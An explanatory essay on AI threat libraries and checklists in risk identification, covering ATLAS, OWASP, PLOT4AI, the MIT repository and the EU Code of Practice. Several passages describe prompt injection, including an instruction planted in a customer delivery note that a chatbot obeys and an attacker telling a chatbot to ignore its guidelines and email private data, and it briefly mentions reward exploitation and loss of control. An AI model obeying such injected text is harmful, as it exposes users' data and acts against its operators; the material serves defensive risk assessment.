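# What threat libraries leave out: checklists and open-ended analysis in AI risk identification

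## What a threat library is and how it is used

A threat library, or catalogue, is a published list of ways in which an AI system can fail, come under attack or cause harm. Its makers intend it for many teams, each of which goes through the same entries to see which apply to its own system. Some libraries are databases with more than a thousand entries, some are decks of cards, and one is an appendix to a European code of practice.

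### Threats, hazards and risks

Most of the vocabulary comes from risk management standards that predate modern AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through these standards stage by stage and examines where they are hard to apply to the most capable AI systems. The standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, which is the natural one for a list of things that can go wrong.

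A hazard is a property or state, such as high voltage, that can cause harm when something triggers it. The broader term "risk source" also includes things that are not harmful in themselves, such as poor data or unclear authority over a decision.

"Threat" has a less settled meaning. In cybersecurity the word usually implies an attacker. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps providers of the most advanced AI models comply with the EU's AI Act, uses "risk modelling" where others would write "threat modelling", because the second term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Makers of AI threat libraries use the word more broadly, counting biased outputs and inaccessible interfaces as threats along with break-ins. For them, a threat is any way the system can fail, come under attack or cause harm.

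ISO defines risk identification as "finding, recognising and describing risks". A team first settles the scope of the assessment and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks, analyses them (how likely, how severe), evaluates them against the criteria it set, and treats those that are too high, usually by adding safeguards. Before the analysis, the team normally enters the risks in a risk register, a running record where it also notes how it found each one and under what assumptions.

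The later steps cover only the risks found during identification. In the European code, providers analyse "each identified systemic risk" and then decide whether it is acceptable. An unidentified risk therefore gets no estimate and no safeguard, unless a safeguard meant for something else happens to cover it. A later test or an accident can send the team back to identification, but until then the risk is missing from the register.

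Ziosi and colleagues describe two broad ways to identify risks. A team can start from risks that others have already documented, or it can work in a more open-ended way, for instance by drawing on what experts and stakeholders know. Open-ended analysis here means a search that starts from the system, its users or its observed behaviour rather than from a list. Ziosi and colleagues also cite Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques for AI in 2023. Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies of risk because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture, but warn that a taxonomy may convey a misleading sense of completeness.

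### Where the entries come from

How people compile a library decides a good deal about what ends up in it.

One way to build a threat library is to collect attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a library of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. An unofficial copy of one entry, insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, is labelled "Realized", with a note that the technique has been used in real attacks. The compilers of a library built this way can support it with real cases. However, it is based on past attacks and has no obvious place for a failure without an attacker.

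Another method is to collect what researchers have written. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents the AI Risk Repository, a database of over 1,700 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. Each entry links to its source paper and includes quotations and page numbers. The frameworks must overlap a good deal, so the number of distinct risks is presumably well below 1,700.

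The repository also illustrates the difference between a library and a taxonomy, which is a scheme of categories for sorting threats. One of its two taxonomies sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The other sorts them by who or what caused the risk (an AI, a human, other), whether the outcome was intended (yes, no, other), and when it arises (before deployment, after deployment, other). Every conceivable risk fits one of the 27 resulting combinations, because each list includes "other", a catch-all category for everything the remaining entries do not name. The scheme therefore covers every risk in name, but someone who knew only the 27 combinations would not know any specific threat.

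PLOT4AI, the Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, began as a tool for conversation. The privacy engineer Isabel Barberá published it in 2022 with 86 threats, and her conference talk *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025) reports over 138 in the new version. *PLOT4AI*, the entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists eight domains, including cybersecurity, bias, and accountability. The threats come as cards for workshops and team sessions. In the first edition, each card has a question on one side and advice on mitigation on the other, according to *PLOT4ai*, a product page from Agile Stationery, which sold the deck. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* gives the example of a team that routinely assumes its users are adults and never thinks about threats to children, which one of the deck's questions covers.

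Regulators and the people who draft for them also make lists, to set a minimum. The European Commission's code names four "specified systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A provider that signs the code must run its own search for risks, and must assess these four whatever that search turns up. A short mandatory list like this contains the risks its drafters judged grave enough to make everyone assess, and is not a full inventory of what can go wrong with one company's product.

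### From an entry to a recorded threat

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, entry AML.T0051 in ATLAS, is typical in length and tone. It describes an adversary writing an input that makes a large language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore part of its original instructions and follow the adversary's. The attack may give the adversary a first foothold in the system or a way round its defences. A sub-entry, *Indirect*, covers the case in which the adversary never prompts the model directly. The malicious text sits in a database or on a website, perhaps hidden from the user, and the model reads it along with other content.

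Neither entry describes a particular product, so the team has to supply those details. Shostack + Friends, a threat modelling consultancy, organises the work around four questions. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, how it will respond, and whether it has done all this well. A library helps with the second question, but much less if the team has skipped the first. The instructions in *EoP Cards*, for an older security card game called Elevation of Privilege, follow that order. Players draw a diagram of the system before dealing the cards. Then each player in turn reads a card, says what threat it suggests for this system, and records it. If the player cannot link the card to the system, play moves on.

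A team might use a threat library to review a customer support chatbot that can look up orders and send emails. The team draws a diagram of the customer, the model, the order database and the mail tool, with arrows for the data that flow between them. Someone reads out the entry on indirect injection, and the team looks for arrows that carry text an outsider can write. If customers can type a free-text delivery note, and the chatbot reads the note whenever it looks up the order, the team can record the threat that someone types an instruction into the note and the model obeys it. The security non-profit OWASP includes a related case in its own library. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an attacker directly tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails.

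Neither ATLAS text contains the delivery note. The library worked well here, because its entry prompted someone who knew how the shop works to think of it.

### Lists for finding and lists for doing

Before an operation, a surgical team may go through a checklist to confirm, among other things, that they have the right patient and the right site. Everyone in the room already knows these steps, but somebody in a hurry might skip one. The list's designers could work out every step the procedure requires, so the team has finished checking when it reaches the last item.

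Nobody has a complete account of what can go wrong with an AI system, so a threat library covers only the risks its compilers included. *Checklist use* means working through the library item by item and treating the end of the list as the end of the search. This habit makes sense in an operating theatre, where the team already knows what it has to check, but not when a team is using the library to find risks.

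People often cite the success of checklists in medicine and aviation as evidence for threat libraries. If complications fall after a hospital introduces a checklist, that is a reason to think lists keep people from forgetting what they know. Threat libraries may help in the same way, since a team that forgot about child users would have done better if it had used the deck. But the fall in complications isn't evidence of how well a team with a list finds threats that aren't on it.

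### How a threat escapes a list

An *unlisted threat* is a threat to the system at hand that no item in the library in use describes. A library's *coverage* is the share of relevant threats it contains, where the relevant threats are either those that matter for a given system or those in a stated reference set. A list can miss a threat in several ways, and counting entries does not reveal all of them.

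The most obvious gap in a threat library is a missing item. OpenAI launched ChatGPT seven months after the first PLOT4AI deck came out. Barberá presents the second version as a necessary update in response, with threats from generative AI and from agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over several steps. A team that assessed a chatbot with the 2022 deck had to think of those threats itself. Missing items are also the easiest gaps to fix, and Barberá invites users to report them.

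A missing category is worse, because not even a heading prompts the user to look for the threat. LINDDUN, a well-known framework for privacy threats from KU Leuven, has seven categories, such as linking separate pieces of data about a person or disclosing too much of it. Barberá built PLOT4AI to extend LINDDUN to AI, and the Agile Stationery page lists the categories she added: technique and processes, ethics and human rights, accessibility, safety, and security. LINDDUN is about privacy, so leaving these out is not a flaw, but someone who used it alone to assess a medical AI system could answer every prompt carefully and never consider whether the system might injure a patient.

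A library can list every individual threat and still miss a dangerous combination. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace, stresses that risks often come from the unexpected interaction of two or more capabilities, and that minor risks can add up to a serious one when parts of a system interact. A library can include a combination once somebody has thought of it, as in OWASP's example of a support chatbot. The injected instruction, the access to private data and the ability to send mail are each tolerable in some products, but together they let an attacker steal customer records. However, 138 threats make 9,453 possible pairs, even before counting groups of three, which is too many for a workshop to review.

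Finally, an item can be in the library but too general to help anyone recognise what is about to go wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a subdomain for systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". Almost any malfunction fits that description, so a team can tick it without learning anything about its own product. In the card game, this problem is visible when a player cannot connect the card to the diagram and the turn passes. Anyone who measures coverage by matching threats to headings will count such a threat as covered, even though the team missed it.

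### Unlisted and unknown

People could have foreseen some of the threats that a library doesn't list, as the two-by-two table below shows. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether we are aware of them and whether we understand them. People often call this a Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous. The examples in the cells follow theirs.

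| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand it** | *Known known*: a model exploits a flaw in the score that training pushes it to raise, and tests reproduce this reliably | *Unknown known*: an edge case that existing theory explains but current tests skip |
| **Do not understand it** | *Known unknown*: a jump in capabilities that past trends lead people to expect, without telling them what form it will take | *Unknown unknown*: a new kind of failure from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated |

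A threat library helps most with unknown knowns, which are things a team knows but has not thought to apply. The team that forgot about children, for example, already understood that children differ from adults, and a card could have reminded them in a minute. Listing a threat does not necessarily make it a known known. Loss of control is on the European list, but how it would come about is still disputed, so it remains a known unknown.

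The matrix does not specify who "we" are. A threat may be an unknown unknown to one team even though another organisation published it a year earlier. For example, one of OWASP's prompt injection scenarios involves no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it uses a language model on the application and triggers the instruction. The ATLAS entry on prompt injection refers to an adversary and malicious prompts, and does not describe this case. A team relying only on that entry would face a threat that was missing from its list but already described by OWASP.

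So a threat that is unlisted in a particular library may be unknown to some people and known to others. Some unlisted threats are unknown to everyone, and for those a team can do little beyond watching the system closely and leaving a margin for surprise. A team can find others by checking different libraries or by asking people, such as a support worker who has seen customers do strange things with the delivery note.

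## What published catalogues say about their own coverage

People who publish threat libraries usually either call their list comprehensive, by which they seem to mean broad, or warn that it is not exhaustive. A list can be broad without being exhaustive, but a team in a hurry may take "comprehensive" to mean that nothing is missing.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the AI Exchange, over 300 pages on threats and safeguards by a group of more than 170 experts, as comprehensive. The same page describes OWASP's Top 10 for large language models as "not complete, intentionally". The OECD's catalogue presents PLOT4ai as "comprehensive" and names its eight domains without mentioning anything they leave out. The closest thing to a caveat is in an older description of the card data by PLOT4ai's makers, which gives the library's size as 86 threats "(at this moment)".

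### Why the lists have gaps

Some gaps come from a catalogue's criteria for entries. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide to securing systems that use AI, describes ATLAS as a collection of techniques from real attacks and from "realistic demonstrations from AI red teams and security groups". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) An attack that has been worked out on paper but never carried out or demonstrated would not seem to qualify. Kressel and colleagues accept that "not every adversarial action is knowable or controllable". They also point out that accidents, which fall outside ATLAS's focus on adversaries, can have much the same consequences as attacks, and that a defence should deal with them too.

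ATLAS can include a real attack only if the victim or a researcher reports it. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. ATLAS may be biased in a similar way, since companies often have reasons not to disclose attacks on them.

By contrast, the MIT repository includes a risk only after somebody has put it into a classification. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the people who wrote them what else to include, and followed citations in both directions. They then recorded each risk as the source presented it, "without interpretation". No single document covered all 24 of the repository's subdomains, so the merged list is broader than any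 of its sources. But it would still leave out a failure described only in the paper that first reported it or in an incident report, because nobody has yet classified it.

Every list also covers only what had been added by a certain date. The MIT team started with 43 documents and had added 22 more by March 2025, which brought the total to 1,612 risks. The figures on its website have since risen. PLOT4ai listed 86 threats from 2022 until Barberá presented the second version in 2025. OWASP updates the Exchange continuously, but its roadmap still lists the security of autonomous multi-agent systems among the priorities for a major update "before summer 2026". If a team downloads a copy of a list that is still being updated, the copy won't include later additions.

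Other omissions are a matter of scope. Kressel and colleagues leave out fairness, equity, explainability and reliability, which they say are not directly related to security. Their guide therefore doesn't cover a support chatbot that quotes the wrong refund, unless an attacker caused the error. PLOT4ai's scope has widened over the years. The P in its name stands for "Privacy" in the older description and "Practical" in the current one.

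Catalogue makers also have to judge which risks matter most, and they don't always agree. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has a list of twelve AI risks, which Kressel and colleagues reproduce. It includes confabulation (confident but false output), environmental impacts, and poorly documented third-party components. It omits loss of control, which providers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign the safety chapter of the European code. The list also has no catch-all category, so a team that found a loss-of-control risk would have no obvious place to record it.

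OWASP is more open about its selection. It describes a top ten as "more for awareness" and says its language model list omits, for example, "the security of prompts". That presumably means protecting prompts from theft or tampering, since prompt injection is the first item on the list. The ten-item limit also excludes any further risks, however serious they may be.

Some threats depend on facts that only the user of the list has. In 2020 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, offered its taxonomy of AI threats as a baseline from which others would work out attack scenarios for particular uses and sectors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the technical controls in its guidance on AI risks as "by no means exhaustive" and tells institutions that they must still assess the risks of their own data processing (EDPS,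 2025). The guidance also does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. A ranking would make little sense without knowledge of the system, because the same inaccurate output might be a nuisance in a meeting summary but do serious harm in a medical file.

Finally, some disclaimers are meant to protect the publisher. The OECD states in its catalogue that it neither vets nor endorses the tools and is not responsible for problems that result from the links. This notice has nothing to do with coverage, and the OECD would presumably keep it even if PLOT4AI listed every threat. The EDPS warning both gives institutions accurate information about the list and makes clear who is responsible for whatever the list leaves out.

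### Which gaps more work could close

Makers could close some of these gaps with more time and money, but not all of them.

| Reason for the gap | Could more work close it? |
|---|---|
| Only demonstrated attacks, or risks from published classifications, qualify | Partly. Faster reporting shortens the wait, but somebody still has to suffer, stage or publish the threat first |
| The list stops at a certain date | Yes, until people start building a new kind of system |
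| The makers chose a limited scope | Yes. They can widen it, or users can add a second list |
| The makers kept only what they judged most serious | Yes, but a longer list takes longer to use |
| The threat depends on the user's own system | No. Someone who knows the system has to supply it |
| The publisher wants to limit its liability | No, because the disclaimer isn't about a gap |

Even makers who did all of this work could not prove that the result was complete. The fifth row matters most for a team about to assess a system. A threat missing from one list because of the list's date or scope may appear in another, but no list contains the shop's delivery note from the earlier example, because only people at the shop know that the chatbot reads it.

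Most disclaimers do not help the team tell these cases apart. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, covers a broad range of the value chain "but is not exhaustive". A reader learns that there are gaps but not where they are.

Ziosi and colleagues call their list of open problems in risk management illustrative, and warn that an area with few listed problems is not necessarily in better shape or less important. It may be too poorly understood for people to say what the problems are. The same caution makes sense for threat libraries. Slattery and colleagues report that only 5% of the documents behind the MIT repository discuss risks from several AI systems interacting. This reflects what people had written about by then, and a team whose agents interact should probably treat the thin coverage as a reason to look harder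 for such risks.

### The European code's two routes

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets rules for providers, so a disclaimer about its coverage would not have been enough. Measure 2.1 requires providers to use two methods to identify systemic risks. To count as systemic in the legal sense, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

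One route is the fixed list of four specified risks, among them loss of control and cyber offence. The other is an open search in three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights, and to society as a whole. It must take into account what it knows about its own and similar models, including incidents and near misses, as well as outside information. For the latter, the code suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels, and interviews with members of the public.
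2. The provider analyses the nature and sources of each candidate, for instance how fast the harm could arrive and how hard it would be to undo.
3. On that basis, the provider decides which candidates really are systemic risks of this model.

The five types exclude very little. "Society as a whole" is close to a catch-all, and the appendix's examples range from major accidents to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. A provider has more room to exclude risks at the third step. For example, it might list the risk that lonely users become dependent on a chatbot, which would come under public mental health, one of the appendix's examples. It might then drop that risk by arguing that much weaker models have the same effect, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could not drop cyber offence this way, because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, which count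 as identified from the start.

The code requires providers to consider four risks and leaves the rest to their judgement. This seems reasonable if the provider searches for other risks in good faith, but it works less well if the provider wants a short list, since each additional risk means more evaluations and paperwork.

The drafters tried to stop readers from treating the lists as complete. According to the glossary, "including" and other forms of the word introduce "a non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required". When Appendix 1.3 states that model capabilities "include" fourteen items, a provider must therefore consider at least those fourteen and should expect there to be more. The appendix also lists ten propensities, meaning tendencies in how a model behaves, and thirteen other sources of risk, such as access to tools and the number of users. It treats all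 37 as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources". Without the glossary definition, a lawyer might argue that a provider need only consider the listed items.

Some of the code's wording is closed. The drafters introduce the five types and the four specified risks with "the following", and nothing there suggests a fifth specified risk, so adding one would presumably take an amendment. However, under the code, signatories should also interpret its text in light of its purpose and the pace of AI development. According to a recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the code's aims, they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Providers therefore can't limit the open search to harms that have already happened, whereas a library of documented attacks covers only past events.

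In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online edition of the code, still had the July 2025 wording of the risk identification commitment. But the practical requirements for providers could change without an amendment, because the code requires them to read it together with any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that assesses compliance.

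### Whether testing for one risk can reveal another

Measure 3.2 of the code requires providers to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is part of the analysis stage, which providers carry out separately for each risk they have already identified. It is meant to improve their understanding of that risk rather than to find unlisted threats.

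Testers who are measuring how well a model can hack a practice network may still notice a new behaviour that has nothing to do with hacking. Measure 2.1 of the code requires the provider to consider relevant information about the model the next time it identifies risks, so the discovery can inform that work. The provider may also repeat the steps of the analysis as it learns more.

How much evaluators find depends on where they look. A test of cyber offence does not involve a lonely person who talks to the model every evening for six months. If the provider has already dropped emotional dependence from its list, nothing in Measure 3.2 requires anyone to set up such a test. The staffing rules require evaluation teams to have expertise in the risk they are testing, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. That makes sense for a team judging whether a model could help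 build a weapon, but a weapons expert is not especially likely to notice a threat to mental health.

Monitoring after release has a better chance of turning up a new risk. The code also places it under the analysis of identified risks, but its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums. Users can report something strange without knowing which risks the provider has identified. However, people are already using the model by then.

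The code also requires a safety margin when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the limits of the assessment, and the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A provider that had missed a serious risk in an earlier model could take this as a reason to set a wider margin for risks it may have missed this time. The text doesn't require that reading, and it would be hard to decide how wide the margin for an unidentified risk should be.

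### Taxonomies reduce blind spots and may hide them

The European drafters combined a list with an open search, and the general risk management literature supports having both. Ziosi and colleagues cite IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, for the distinction between documented risks and open-ended analysis. The standard also describes structured techniques that start from the system. In one, a team applies general prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more" or "less", to each part of a process and asks what would happen.

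Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies for reducing blind spots, but they warn that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness when there are no empirical data behind it. They add that a taxonomy takes a long time to develop.

The recommendation and the warning are compatible because they apply to different stages of the assessment. During the search, a heading such as "accessibility" can remind a team of users it had forgotten. Afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to keep looking, a misleading sense of completeness can lead even a team that benefited from the headings to stop too early.

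The condition about empirical data is important because some confidence in a taxonomy would be justified if people had compared it with many later failures and found that it covered nearly all of them. Without such a comparison, a tidy taxonomy looks complete because every category has something in it. OWASP has a similar worry about its own field, and says that the Exchange links to other sources because a text can otherwise "incorrectly" suggest that it is complete. Links help if a team follows them, but they also make it easier to believe that the Exchange and its linked sources together contain everything that matters.

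Ziosi and colleagues cite no experiment for either half of Koessler and Schuett's view. Both halves are plausible, but a team can't tell from them how large the effects are, or whether the benefit of the headings outweighs the harm of stopping early.

### When auditors adopt the list

People use a list differently in an audit than in a workshop. A workshop team can skip entries that do not apply or pursue ideas that are not on the list, while an auditor compares the system with criteria and must be able to justify each finding.

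OWASP recommends the Top 10 to people who want to learn the main problems quickly, and directs anyone who wants to audit an application to its AI Security Verification Standard, a "structured checklist" with three levels of verification. Other lists have reached auditors without a separate version for audits. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a chapter of guidance for auditors, presents PLOT4ai's threat cards as an aid and says there are 86, the number in the 2022 edition. An auditor who relied on those cards would be checking today's chatbots against threats identified before ChatGPT was released.

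Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who base their criteria on conventional IT systems may fail to address important threats that are specific to AI. They respond by giving assessors more criteria, linking AI threats to security controls from NIST's catalogue and providing some thirty pages of interview questions with answers. This should help with the threats they include. But they state that their guide addresses "many" of the techniques in ATLAS, not all of them. ATLAS itself leaves out attacks that nobody has carried out or demonstrated, so the list of threats has been narrowed at least twice before an assessor uses it.

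Lists also end up in standards. OWASP reports that it contributed 70 pages of the Exchange to a draft European security standard for the AI Act and another 70 to an international one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* is meant partly for people who write codes and standards. They can copy an entry into a requirement and leave out the introduction's statement that the catalogue is not exhaustive. Companies that comply with the standard may then never learn that the catalogue was incomplete.

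Even a disclaimer that survives has limited effects, though it can settle who is responsible. Under the EDPS guidance, an institution that overlooked a threat could not easily excuse itself by saying that the guidance did not mention it. Under the European code, adherence is likewise not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. This matters after something has gone wrong, and the prospect of liability may persuade some organisations to look further beforehand.

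But a disclaimer that the list is incomplete gives the auditor nothing to check. Suppose an auditor reviews the shop's chatbot against a list that includes indirect prompt injection. The company shows that the chatbot filters text from websites and uploaded files, and the auditor accepts that it has dealt with the entry. Nobody mentions delivery notes, which can also carry injected instructions. The auditor may know that the list is incomplete but can't report that as a finding against the company. The company gets credit for every listed item it can document, but not for the afternoon its support staff spend thinking about what else customers might type.

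One remedy is to require the search itself, which Measure 7.3 of the code does by making providers describe in their report to the AI Office how they looked for risks under the five broad types. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. The measure does not expressly require them to report the candidates they considered and then dropped, but another provision requires them to keep a record of key decisions in the assessment, and the AI Office can request that record. An official could therefore find out that a provider had considered emotional dependence and why it dropped it.

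A requirement of this kind can itself become a checklist item. A provider can accurately report that it consulted experts and reviewed the literature even if its search was half-hearted. Auditors can check who took part and what they examined, but not what they failed to think of. Auditors could also ask which recorded risks came from outside the list. If none did, the list may fit the system unusually well, but the team more likely stopped when it reached the last item.

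## Whether a list of threats can be complete

Catalogue makers mostly attribute the gaps in their lists to scope, dates and entry criteria, all of which they could change. Critics of risk analysis have argued more broadly that no list of things that can go wrong could ever be complete. They raised this objection against the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the risk from nuclear power plants by working through accident scenarios. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) paraphrase the critics as saying that the real list of scenarios is infinite and every analysis is finite, so every analysis leaves out scenarios that nobody thought of.

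Kaplan and Garrick accept that a risk analysis can't list every threat. They reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete.

Having infinitely many possible threats does not by itself make a finite list incomplete. As Kaplan and Garrick point out, the entries in a risk analysis are categories. "Pipe break" covers breaks of every size, and there are infinitely many sizes. A short list can therefore cover infinitely many events, just as "odd" and "even" cover all the whole numbers. To show that a threat library is incomplete, a critic needs some reason to expect threats that none of its entries describes.

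### Four reasons to expect gaps

Critics can argue that a list of threats for general-purpose AI cannot be complete because nobody fixes the system's uses in advance, threats combine, attackers adapt to defences, and capabilities change after the makers finish the list. Each reason holds for some systems but not others.

A system's safe operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it is safe to run. For general-purpose AI, Wisakanto and colleagues call this envelope "far from intuitive". An engineer assessing a lift knows that it will carry people between floors, but the developer of a language model does not know whether the next customer will ask it for recipes or for drug doses. The same behaviour can also be harmless in one place and a threat in another. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a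 DNS server, which looks up internet addresses. Answering queries from anyone is the purpose of a public server, but it is a vulnerability in a server meant for one organisation's network.

The 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* can be combined into 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2) and 2,024 triples (24 × 23 × 22 ÷ 6). At five minutes each, a team would need 23 hours for the pairs and about 169 hours, or more than four working weeks, for the triples. A determined team could therefore discuss every pair, but hardly any team would get through all the triples.

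Most of these combinations are no worse than their parts. Pairing the energy use of data centres with users' exposure to toxic content, for example, creates no obvious new danger. The counts set an upper bound on the search at this level of detail, but they do not measure the risk. They also leave out combinations within a single subdomain, such as two security flaws that an attacker exploits one after the other.

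Engineers can rule out some combinations by keeping components apart, so that a failure in one cannot reach another. This works less well for modern AI. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast it with a power grid, whose failure rate an assessor can calculate from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network does not divide into parts like these. Some combinations also involve systems from several companies, and a company could understand every fault in its own system without foreseeing them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks to society from AI, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

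Attackers complicate any list of threats because they respond to what defenders do. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, write that computer security deals with "sentient opponents, not stray alpha particles or metal fatigue". Attackers can read a published threat library as easily as defenders can, and learn from it what a careful company has probably checked. Spring describes a similar problem with software updates. Attackers study an update to work out which flaw it fixes, then go after systems whose owners have not installed it.

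However, much of this adaptation does not produce an unlisted threat. If a filter blocks one wording of an injected instruction and the attacker finds another, the filter is out of date, but the ATLAS entry on prompt injection still describes the attack. Adaptation is also irrelevant to accidents, and matters less for a system that outsiders cannot reach.

The last reason is that the system changes. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling an advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. New releases and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) alter what a model does, and a model may also satisfy its objective in ways its designers did not anticipate. This shows that a list can go out of date, but not that it was incomplete when it was finished. A company can prevent some of the change by keeping one version of the model and giving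 it no new tools, although users may still find new uses for it.

All four reasons are much weaker for a narrow system in a closed setting. Suppose a model in a sorting office reads handwritten postcodes, and the software around it accepts only a valid code or "unreadable". The model can return the wrong code, reject a code it should have read, guess at one it should have rejected, or return nothing in time. This list of failures is complete because the designers fixed the possible outputs. A list of causes would still be open-ended, since a misreading might come from smudged ink, a dirty camera or a style of handwriting missing from the training data. A list of consequences would also be open-ended if some of the parcels contain medicine.

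For these four reasons, nobody can credibly claim to have a complete list of threats for a general-purpose system that is open to the public. A particular list may still include every serious threat, so a critic who thinks it misses one has to find it.

### An argument from computer science

Spring argues for a more ambitious claim, that software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. In his model, a vulnerability is a set of states in which a program violates a security policy. Labelling every state of any program as secure or insecure would require knowing how many states the program goes through, and therefore whether it ever stops running. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so no such labelling method can exist. Rice's theorem extends the limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

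Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so in principle someone could check every state of an isolated program. But Spring calculates that a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, whereas cryptographers regard 10^77 possibilities as too many for an attacker to search. He adds that almost no modern program is isolated, and a network connection gives a program something close to unlimited memory.

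The conclusion that there are always more vulnerabilities doesn't follow from Turing's proof. Turing ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program could still have no vulnerabilities, and people can sometimes prove that a particular program has a particular property. Spring himself gives the example of Microsoft, which eliminates many types of programming error in one component of Windows by using formally verified code to process network messages. But formal verification covers only the properties that somebody chose to check, and as Spring says, a correct implementation of a bad design is still vulnerable.

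Spring's argument also applies only loosely to threat libraries, which list kinds of threat rather than states of a machine. For example, "The team forgot that children would use the product" isn't a state of the program. His argument is a good reason not to expect software to generate a complete list of flaws automatically, but the case that a threat library can't be complete has to rest mainly on how people use, attack and change AI systems.

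### Lists that are complete by definition

A defender of lists might reply that completeness is easy to achieve, because every threat is either deliberate or accidental and arises either before or after deployment. If "accidental" means "not deliberate", the four resulting categories cover every possible threat.

A list of threats can be complete if it divides the cases exhaustively, a principle safety engineers use in fault trees. The root of a fault tree is the event engineers want to avoid, and each branch divides the cases by some condition, such as whether a valve is working. Critch and Russell explain that the ends of the branches cover every circumstance as long as the options at each fork are logically exhaustive. They build their own taxonomy this way, asking, for example, whether one identifiable group is accountable for the AI system, whether its creators expected a major effect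 on society, and whether they meant to harm anyone. The answers lead to six types of harm, from diffuse responsibility to weapons made by states.

Critch and Russell also show that exhaustiveness by itself is worth little. Someone could sort all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, and the two resulting categories would cover every risk without being useful to anyone.

Like the 27 combinations in the MIT causal taxonomy, the four boxes name no specific threats. The malicious delivery note from the shop example, voice-cloning fraud and the theft of a model all belong under "deliberate, after deployment". Broader categories make it easier to cover everything, but their headings give a team less help in thinking of threats.

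A claim that a list is exhaustive can depend on a hidden assumption. Critch and Russell discuss an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted risks by intent and timing. They argue that it was not exhaustive because it assumed that a system's creators shared one intention. There may be no shared intention when several systems built for different purposes interact. Calling every unintended outcome accidental would repair the scheme, but the category "accidental, after deployment" would then cover everything from the flash crash to a mistranslated menu.

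A partition is still useful if one of its questions leads people to consider risks they would otherwise overlook. Under harm for which nobody in particular is accountable, Critch and Russell describe automated companies that trade more and more with each other until they no longer serve human needs. Many assessments of a single AI system would miss this risk. Even with the partition's question as a prompt, though, someone still had to imagine the scenario.

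Kaplan and Garrick propose a different way to complete a list. They define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. They add scenario N+1, "other", to the N scenarios that the analysts have thought of. It contains all the rest, which makes the list "logically complete". They admit that this looks like a trick, but it lets people stop arguing about whether the analysts forgot something and start asking how probable "other" is.

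As evidence, Kaplan and Garrick point out that no scenario in this category has ever happened. If one had, the analysts would have added it to the list. Kaplan and Garrick then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to estimate how often such an event will occur from the years of operation without one.

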